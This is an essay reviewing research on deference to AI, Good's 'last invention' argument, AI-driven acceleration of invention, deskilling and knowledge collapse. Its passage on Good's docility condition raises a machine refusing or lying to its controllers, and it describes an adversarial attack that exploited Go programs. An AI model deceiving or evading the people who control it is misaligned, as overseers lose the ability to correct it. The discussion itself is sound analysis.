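Until people have learned the reasons, they can only accept the answers or reject them. Philosophers use the term epistemic deference for believing something because a better-placed source does, as most patients do with a diagnosis. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers when it is rational to defer to an AI system. One view, which he calls AI Preemptionism, is that a reliable system's answer should entirely replace the user's own reasons, because adding one's own opinion to a better one can only make the result worse.

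Suppose a mechanic has to judge whether each of 100 worn bearings will last until the next planned stop. She gets 80 per cent of them right and an AI system gets 95 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23 bearings, and the AI will be right on 19 of those. The mechanic would get 95 right if she always followed the AI, and 87 or 88 if she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed.

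Lange rejects Preemptionism, partly because the system's answer may not reflect something the user knows. Suppose the mechanic remembers that someone hosed down the housings of five of the 23 bearings, and the AI had no access to that information. If she overrules it on those five and is right about three, the total number of correct answers rises to 96. Overruling helps only when she is right more than half the time in the cases she picks, so she needs a good reason for picking them.

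Lange therefore recommends that users defer to a system by default unless the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system probably missed. He presents this as an alternative to Preemptionism that treats the AI's answer as one reason among others. In practice the two views would often lead to the same belief, since a user who finds none of these conditions defers. Lange thinks few current systems deserve such trust, though some medical imaging systems come close.

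A person who defers in this way can still gain knowledge. The mechanic who fits a bearing with a wider gap because an AI recommended it has the right part and can tell a colleague which one to order. But she lacks the understanding she would need if conditions at the mill changed. If nobody else has grasped the reason for the wider gap either, only AI has the explanation, even though people now know the type number. Lange describes a doctor who similarly follows a diagnosis without knowing which features of a scan led to it.

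Quattrociocchi and colleagues would object that such a person has judged nothing. But if she knows how often the system has been right, she has judged the source. People often judge a source by how confident it sounds, however. In a classic experiment, mock jurors found confident witnesses more credible, and other research suggests that people learn to discount misplaced confidence only with experience. Confidence helps in judging colleagues who hesitate when they are unsure, but not much in judging a model that writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

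Deference also gets harder to manage as AI improves. A person needs some knowledge of the subject to notice that a question lies outside a system's field or that the system has overlooked something. Once no human expert is as reliable as the system, only another AI can provide the disagreement that Lange treats as a reason to pause. But if both systems learned from the same text, they may well make the same mistake.

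## The claim that AI would be the last invention

I. J. Good, a cryptographer at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, thought that a clever enough machine could take over the work of invention, and that people would then never need to invent anything again. The idea has become popular with AI companies. Frey's essay on the subject quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on "solving intelligence" to "solve everything else".

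### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes up only a few lines, and its steps are roughly these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
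3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Being a better designer than any person would not guarantee that a machine could design something better than itself. Good presumably reasoned that if people could build the machine, a far better designer could improve on it. But he compared the machine only with "any man", and no single person would have built it. Thousands of people design today's AI models, chips and data centres. A machine that surpassed each of them might not surpass all of them working together, at least until there were enough copies of it.

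Good's conclusion is more modest than it sounds. He claimed that people would not "need" to invent anything more, not that they would stop inventing or that inventions would stop. Someone who likes designing clocks could keep doing so. The claim is false only if people want some invention that machines can't produce without people doing part of the inventing.

Good derived the claim from the intelligence explosion, but the claim hardly depends on one. A machine that surpassed everyone at all intellectual work could take over the intellectual part of invention even if it never improved on itself. An explosion would mainly affect how good the inventions were and how quickly they came. Showing that an explosion is unlikely therefore does not show that people will still have to invent things.

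The docility condition assumes that people will learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so it has to cooperate before they know how to make it cooperate. They also have to judge whether its advice is good. If it refuses or lies, people need at least one more invention, a way to control it, and they have to make that one without its help.

Good dropped the condition from the conclusions of his paper, where he judged it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Frey also leaves out the condition. But Good took the dangers seriously. He put the machine's value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, while warning that "the sign is uncertain", and he mentioned that the human race might become redundant. Good (1962) had earlier imagined machines making major advances in medicine every month. Human scientists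 "might have to take a back seat", but he still pictured the robots taking orders from people.

### Why holding most knowledge is not enough

An AI system could hold nearly all useful knowledge and still not be ultraintelligent. Good estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and he believed that a machine of the 1960s could already store that many. He didn't think this made the machine a great thinker, because "the greatest mental achievements depend on more than memory". A chess program could sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, but he likewise called this a hollow victory and suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game.

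AI's coverage share has the same limitation, because it leaves out whatever nobody has discovered yet. A system with a coverage share of 100 per cent could answer every question that anyone can answer and still never invent a new kind of bearing.

A large exclusive share would be better evidence of inventiveness, but a single weak link could still hold back an invention. Frey's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986. Its engines and software were world-class, but a small rubber O-ring seal failed in the cold. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had warned against launching in such low temperatures. The people involved therefore had the knowledge they needed, and the weak link was the decision to launch anyway.

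### The steps that stay slow

Frey assumes for the sake of argument that future AI can learn, experiment and find original solutions. He argues that even then, an idea becomes an invention only after several further steps. An AI system might find a promising drug in a day, but someone still has to take it through clinical trials, manufacture it at scale and get a regulator's approval. As AI automates the early steps, people move to the ones that remain.

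Suppose an invention takes ten years of work, and AI does eight years' worth of that work 100 times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. The eight years shrink to about a month, so the whole job takes 2.08 years and is 4.8 times faster. Even if AI did the eight years' work instantly, the job would still take two years, so it can never be more than five times faster.

If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the work as a whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. The table gives some examples.

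| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Software may be close to the top row. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that works for the customer. He argues that AI speeds up only the coding, which was perhaps a third of the work. If so, even instant coding would make the whole job only one and a half times faster.

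The calculation treats the amount of slow work as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. If nine out of ten drugs fail in trials, and AI could identify the ones that would succeed, the same number of trials would produce ten times as many drugs. Companies can also run many projects at once. Each project might still take two years, but the number of inventions per year could rise far more than fivefold if there were enough laboratories and patients.

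More importantly, a step can be slow without needing people to invent anything. A cancer trial takes years because doctors have to wait to see whether patients relapse, and it would take just as long if an AI system designed and ran it. Good claimed that people would not need to invent, which could be true even if inventions arrived slowly. Frey's weak links count against this claim only where people have to supply ideas or know-how, as Frey believes they did in Ford's and Toyota's factories.

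### Better than people, or better than people with AI?

Frey also objects that AI would have to outperform people who are using AI. People would have to become unnecessary even as its partners or supervisors. He thinks this is unlikely because people and machines have different blind spots, so combining their judgement "continues to beat either one alone".

His evidence comes from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. But in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into positions unlike those they had trained on. The amateur slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while playing elsewhere as a distraction. A reasonably good human player would have seen the danger, but the program didn't defend the group until it was too late.

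The researchers had found this weakness by training another program to attack the first one, and the amateur then learned the trick from the attacking program's games. This fits Frey's point that a person with AI can beat an AI, but it's poor evidence that the person was needed, because the attacking program could win by itself. In a 2024 follow-up, some of the same researchers tried three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

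Good could reply that a program that loses to an amateur isn't ultraintelligent at Go. That would protect his claim, but it would make it much harder to tell when a machine meets his definition. Go programs had been beating champions for about seven years before anyone demonstrated this weakness.

Outside Go, people often make a good system's results worse. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Results were also worse for making decisions than for creating content.

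Like the mechanic judging worn bearings, the people in these experiments may often have overruled the wrong answers. The meta-analysis is evidence against Frey's general claim. But the experiments predate today's models, and inventing may be more like creating content than choosing between two diagnoses.

Newer results suggest that the machine partner is getting stronger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of decisions that its models and human researchers made in AI research. A model from April 2026 beat the researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. A human partner who could recognise the other 36 per cent of cases would still be useful, but the comparison didn't test whether anyone could.

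People also steered the AI systems behind the best-known mathematical results of autumn 2026, and nobody has reported what the models would have done without that help. To test Frey's objection properly, researchers would need to give the same open problems to AI alone and to AI with expert partners. They should also include a group in which a second, differently trained AI replaces the expert, because people are necessary only if another AI can't do their part.

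### Who answers for the invention

According to Frey, the last-invention claim also requires that responsibility can be automated along with thinking. If a bridge collapses or a drug harms patients, the public expects someone to answer for it, and a machine can't go to prison or lose its licence. Narayanan similarly argues that delivering software involves understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it. He compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the lifting.

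This is a good reason to expect people to keep some jobs. It's a weaker objection to Good's claim, because the official who approves a drug hasn't invented it. The arrangements could also change. For example, a company could accept liability for a machine that none of its employees fully understands and buy insurance against the damage.

The objection is more serious if people have to invent something new in order to take responsibility. Suppose an AI designs a paper machine so unlike earlier ones that the usual safety tests don't apply. Inspectors could ask the AI to invent a test, but they would be relying on the system they were supposed to check. They therefore have a good reason to invent at least part of the test themselves, even if the AI would be better at it. Good's condition about docility raises the same difficulty, because it also has people depending on the machine to tell them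 how to keep it under control.

### Weak links in a whole economy

Economists have built models to estimate how much such bottlenecks slow growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that are all essential. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, as follows:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

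σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and Jones and Tonetti set it below 1. If σ is ½, the formula simplifies to 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …), which works the same way as the speed-up calculation. Ten tasks with an output of 10 each give a total of 1. If machines make the output of nine of them infinite, the total rises only to 10, because the tenth task limits it. With a smaller σ, the gain would be smaller.

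Either people or machines can do each task, and companies switch to machines when that becomes cheaper. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. They also estimate that if American companies had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the existing kinds of machine kept improving, 87 per cent of the growth in private business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks rather than improving them at the same ones. If invention works in the same way, an AI that keeps getting better at having ideas will matter less than one that can also run the experiments.

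These figures are preliminary. For one input, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks companies had automated in each year, and they describe this measurement as heroic.

In simulations where automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation, growth still reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix (a grid of numbers) very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

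One reply is that companies will automate the slow steps too. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model raise productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies have strong incentives to aim their research at the steps that slow them down. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. And it has no separate category for digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

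Tom Davidson and three other economists have built a model with some of these features. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth in their model can become infinite despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. So a reasonable model can give either result, depending on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and data from past decades may be a poor guide to that speed.

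### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. They illustrate this pace by compressing the century after 1925 into a decade. People would then walk on the moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific.

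The argument starts by comparing how fast research effort by humans and by AI grows. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it can run about ten times as much AI of a given quality as it could a year earlier. Together, these two trends multiply AI's research effort by about 25 each year.

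Suppose AI's effort equals people's, so that each contributes one unit. If these trends continue, the total will be 26 units a year later and about 626 the year after that. Even if the pace of progress rose only with the square root of effort, 100 units would make it ten times faster than with people alone. The total would reach 100 units about a year and a half after AI's effort matched people's.

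But these units measure thinking, and invention also needs experiments. The trends may not last, and progress may get harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

The speed-up formula helps show where they disagree with Frey. If a fifth of the work stays as slow as it is now, invention can't become ten times faster. But if the other four fifths go 100 times faster, the slow fifth has to become only about 2.2 times faster for invention as a whole to become ten times faster. Frey's argument therefore works only if the slow steps can't be made even modestly faster.

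Some of the delays in bringing an invention into use are probably avoidable. Vaccines had often taken ten years or more to develop, but regulators authorised the first ones against COVID-19 within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. Companies overlapped steps they would normally do in sequence, and governments paid for factories before the trial results were in. They did this without much help from AI. But the case was exceptional because the disease was spreading so fast that trials quickly showed whether the vaccines protected people. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia couldn't finish in a few months, however much a government spent on it.

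Even a century of progress in a decade wouldn't mean that people could stop inventing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such rapid progress to bring new weapons and new ways to seize power, some of them before there is AI that people could trust to deal with them. They want people to start designing institutions now for problems such as the rights of digital beings. So for a while, rapid progress might increase the need for people to invent things, at least laws and treaties.

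### Would better AI keep producing better AI?

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the case for AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported.

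A central difficulty is that research tends to have diminishing returns, because people find the easier improvements first. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. The doublings continued only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

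Self-improving AI could do the extra research itself, so the pace of improvement depends on whether the amount of research it does grows faster than the amount it needs. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes twice as much research as the last, and the first takes a year. If each doubling of ability also doubles the research AI does per year, every later doubling takes a year too. If its yearly research grows only 1.6 times with each doubling, the second doubling takes 15 months and the third about 19. If it grows 2.5 times, the second takes about 10 months and the third about 8, and infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Good's argument needs something like the last case, and he gave no reason to expect it.

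Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate which case applies now. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in human staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it can if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, where efficiency rises if a model of the same ability takes less computing power to train;
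- the proportional increase in research effort that comes from a one-point gain in AI's capabilities;
- the number of points that AI gains from a given increase in efficiency.

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the first number at 1, and they put the last at about 6.5. The middle number must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

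To get a rough idea of the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the earlier model came out, studies didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9 per cent per point. An average of 15 per cent would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

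Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so they don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year rather than threefold. If so, and all else is equal, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the 9 per cent figure would already be above it. Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the model assumes. If efficiency gains haven't sped up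 to match, each unit of research is achieving less.

An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. Efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until someone makes the other process more efficient. Computing power might also run short. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

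Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate soon in a narrow range of abilities than in all of them. A program can quickly check whether new code runs faster or a proof is valid, so AI can try thousands of improvements and keep the ones that work. No program can quickly check whether a new management method or dementia treatment works. AI might therefore improve itself very rapidly in software and mathematics while people remain better at much other work. That would be a kind of intelligence explosion, but the AI wouldn't be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, which requires surpassing people at every intellectual activity.

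## What people stop knowing when they rely on AI

The share of knowledge that only AI holds grows when AI makes discoveries, and also when people forget or never learn things that AI can still supply. But if the paper mill's mechanic gets worse at diagnosing bearings, her colleagues and the mechanics at other mills can still do it. The skill disappears only when the last person who has it retires without training a successor. In the long run, beginners who never learn are therefore a bigger threat to what humanity knows than experts who get rusty, though rusty experts are the more immediate problem because they check AI's work today.

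### Practising with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues describe their experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and the rest without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17 per cent lower on a test. If the pupils without AI averaged 60 marks, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50.

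Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems, and most of the harm to their test results disappeared. But their test scores did not improve by a comparable amount, so how well pupils do with AI is a poor guide to what they have learned.

Adults can have the same problem. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI weren't significantly faster. Afterwards, they understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, especially if they had used the AI passively. Programmers need to be able to read code and find errors to check what an AI has written.

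Other experiments give mixed results. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Liu and colleagues found that people who had briefly used AI for mathematics and reading gave up sooner and did worse when they had to work without it immediately afterwards. Karny and colleagues found that AI helped people while they had it, but detected no loss of skill and no learning afterwards. These experiments don't establish that anyone permanently loses a skill, since someone who does badly ten minutes after losing access to AI may recover within a day.

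How people use AI may matter more than whether they have it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant and later without it. They asked for more help when it was easy to get, and those who asked did worse later without it. How well they did later depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. But people chose whether to ask, so some of the difference may come from the kind of person who asks for help.

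People can also learn from AI. The call-centre workers kept part of their improvement when their AI assistant broke down. They had to decide each time whether to use its suggestion, which pupils copying an answer may not have done.

### Doctors before and after AI

The most discussed evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can watch the video and flag suspicious spots. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish clinics in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports the study's main result. Before the clinics began to use AI routinely, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations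 they did without AI.

The study has serious weaknesses, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects from the published replies. It covered only 19 doctors. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, although both might be expected to if the doctors had become less skilled. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone.

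In a Norwegian trial, 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They carried out 5,013 examinations in all. The table compares their results with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
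| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian figures count examinations in which the doctor found any polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. The relevant comparison is within each row. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change between the first and final phases, though they had expected the improvement to last.

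The experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in the Polish study corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73, just outside that interval. The trial is therefore some evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but it can't rule out a smaller loss. The result for beginners is less reassuring, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Beginners might also have improved through practice over those two years. Without a comparison group that never used AI, nobody can tell whether AI held them back.

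Two other papers are more positive. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six endoscopists and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of their later examinations. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, called the study's results reassuring. But six doctors is a very small sample, and hospitals that train people with AI may differ from other hospitals in other ways too. The evidence from colonoscopy doesn't yet show whether AI makes doctors worse.

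### Questions that nobody posts any more

When people share what they learn from a problem, it can help others. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers post questions, others answer them, and anyone who later has the same problem can read the answers. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead may get a solution in seconds, but nobody else sees it.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of new questions on the site fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Activity has continued to decline. Other researchers found that people also read and wrote less on Wikipedia about subjects that ChatGPT covers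 well.

ChatGPT probably caused much of the fall, judging by the comparison with regions where it was harder to use. But the comparison doesn't measure how much knowledge people lost. The site may have already answered some of the missing questions. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis, in which case the knowledge has moved rather than disappeared.

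AI's share of knowledge depends partly on where people's solutions are recorded. If a programmer works out a rare fix with a chatbot and the company keeps the conversation for training, a later model may be able to give the fix to everyone. But if the programmer then forgets it and no public page records it, no person can supply it. AI could gain exclusive knowledge this way without discovering anything itself.

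### A model of knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models mathematically what happens if people stop contributing to shared knowledge. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how bearings fail, and context-specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with one bearing at a particular mill. Context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. For example, a list of symptoms doesn't help someone who knows nothing about bearings.

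People gain both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. When a mechanic investigates a failure, she learns about her own machine and also a little about bearings in general. Her mill benefits from what she learns about the machine, but the general knowledge mostly benefits other mills, so she doesn't take it into account when she decides how thoroughly to investigate.

The AI in the basic model supplies only context-specific knowledge. As it becomes more accurate, the mechanic gains less by investigating, so she investigates less and adds less to what mechanics everywhere know about bearings. The next generation then inherits less general knowledge, which makes investigating less useful for them too, so they investigate even less.

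General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model measures the stock of it by its precision, X, which is 1 divided by the variance of people's errors. With the symbols slightly simplified, next year's stock is:

Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(1/(Xₜ + c·eₜ) + d)

Here e is the effort each person puts into learning, c is how much that effort adds once people pool what they learn, and d is how much the world changes in a year. Suppose d is 1 and nobody learns anything. A stock of 0.5 then falls to 0.33, a loss of a third, while a stock of 0.1 falls to 0.091, a loss of an eleventh. Rough knowledge loses a smaller share when the world changes, so it takes less effort to maintain. When the stock is small, cutting it to a tenth cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a hundredth.

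Whether people make that effort depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its payoff changes by 1 per cent. When the stock is small, the payoff is proportional to the square root of the stock, so a stock one tenth the size cuts the payoff to about 0.32 of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls to a tenth, which is more than the hundredth needed, and the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to a thousandth and the stock keeps shrinking towards zero. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10 per cent fall in the payoff from learning makes people learn about a third less.

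If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the level at which the stock of general knowledge settles, but not to zero. If it is above 4, a society keeps a healthy stock only if it starts with more general knowledge than a certain tipping point. Otherwise, its stock falls towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses however much the society starts with.

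In the model, AI can make people worse off even without a collapse. At first, greater accuracy helps people more through better advice than it harms them through lost general knowledge, but later, further increases do more harm than good. Where a collapse is possible and people pool what they learn extremely well, the best level of accuracy is more than 80 per cent of the level that causes a complete collapse. A regulator aiming for the best level would therefore have a margin of less than 20 per cent, and would not know exactly where the danger begins.

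A collapse of this kind wouldn't leave AI holding most of humanity's knowledge. In the basic model, AI has no general knowledge that people lack, so when the stock of general knowledge disappears, AI loses it too and its advice becomes useless. To end up as the only holder, AI would have to preserve or create the general knowledge that people stop maintaining.

### The reply to the model

Kallel and El Louadi accept that when people learn less in private, they may leave less knowledge for everyone else, but object that the model's alarming result depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. They expect it to vary widely, because doctors, lawyers and engineers have to keep learning to satisfy licensing bodies and avoid being sued, whereas someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work may stop learning once a chatbot can fix it. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention that professional standards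 can sustain learning in medicine. So general knowledge might survive in medicine but collapse in a field without such standards.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI at different times and measuring how much each team contributes to shared documents and public discussions. This would be a useful start, but they admit it would capture only the short-run response. The collapse depends on how people behave over many years, during which schools and employers might change what they require.

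They also object that AI can produce general knowledge itself, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein shapes that are now available to biologists everywhere. Suppose people's learning adds 10 units a year to the common stock, and better AI cuts this to 5. The yearly total falls to 7 if AI adds 2 units, but rises to 13 if it adds 8. AI may also help people share more of what they learn, for instance by turning a mechanic's notes into a guide that other mills can use.

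This is a strong objection to the basic model, but Acemoglu and colleagues had already relaxed the assumption in an extension. There, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period, so the stock of that knowledge can no longer fall to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. In another extension, AI also helps people pool their knowledge, and the harmful effect remains unless the pooling improves quickly enough. They don't consider the possibility that AI makes more discoveries of its own as its advice improves. The stock could then grow even as people learn less.

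Mathematics may already fit that case, given the results AI companies published in autumn 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves list formal proof, games and the search for algorithms as fields where AI can create new knowledge, because a program can check the results. Their basic model is more plausible for bearings at old paper mills, where somebody has to investigate each failure.

Kallel and El Louadi add that people have worried about mental decline before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, yet writing greatly extended what people could remember together. Past false alarms are a reason for caution, but they concede that AI differs from writing because it can replace reasoning as well as storage. They suggest that a better test is whether AI's advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing, as it should if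 the model is right.

### Narrower knowledge

People could also keep learning as much as before but end up knowing a smaller range of things. In 2025 Peterson used "knowledge collapse" for this different problem, a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) give two reasons it might happen: models' answers are less varied than the text they learned from, and asking a model is becoming easier than going to a library.

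Suppose 100 mechanics together know 40 causes of an overheating bearing, and an AI model nearly always gives the same five. New mechanics who learn only from the AI may know those five very well and never hear of the other 35. Those 35 may still be in old manuals, so in principle people could recover them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' economic model, by contrast, old manuals wouldn't help much, because the world would have changed since they were written.

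There is good evidence for the first step. Peter and colleagues cite a comparison by Wright and colleagues in which the answers of 27 models contained a significantly narrower set of claims than basic web searches. In their own study, Peter and colleagues asked 29 models for the best solutions to climate change, using 64 versions of the question and repeating each one 50 times. Comparing models before and after the training that makes them helpful to users, they found that this training reduced the range of solutions. A model specialised in climate questions helped preserve a broader range.

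Some narrowing is good, because later training also removes errors and abuse. These experiments measure what models write, not what people learn. Someone who asks follow-up questions or reads other sources might still learn about the rarer solutions.

In *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulate narrowing together with the loss of human ability. In their simulation, people who hand more of their thinking to AI become less able and produce worse data, and AI models that learn from this data become less varied. The result is growth, a fragile balance or decline, depending on how heavily people rely on AI. But the simulation can't be evidence that relying on AI reduces people's ability, because that assumption is built into its equations.

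### From lost knowledge to lost control

Suppose the mill's AI decides when to replace every bearing, and the manager begins to suspect it is making mistakes. Somebody has to judge whether she is right, which is hard even for skilled people. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors who had access to it missed much of what it could have told them. In other experiments, doctors followed wrong AI advice even after training in how such systems work. People who had lost their own skills would probably do even worse, so the mill needs to keep skilled staff, but it can't rely on them to notice every mistake.

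Some faults show up only when people look at many cases together. Sánchez gives the example of a program that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. No one had noticed this weakness in routine use. To catch such a fault, a hospital has to record what happened to its patients and compare it with the predictions.

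Even if the manager does find a fault, she may not be able to do without the system. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how failures involving AI could become catastrophic, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but lose any workable alternative to it. They argue that what matters is whether people can in practice reverse the decision to rely on AI.

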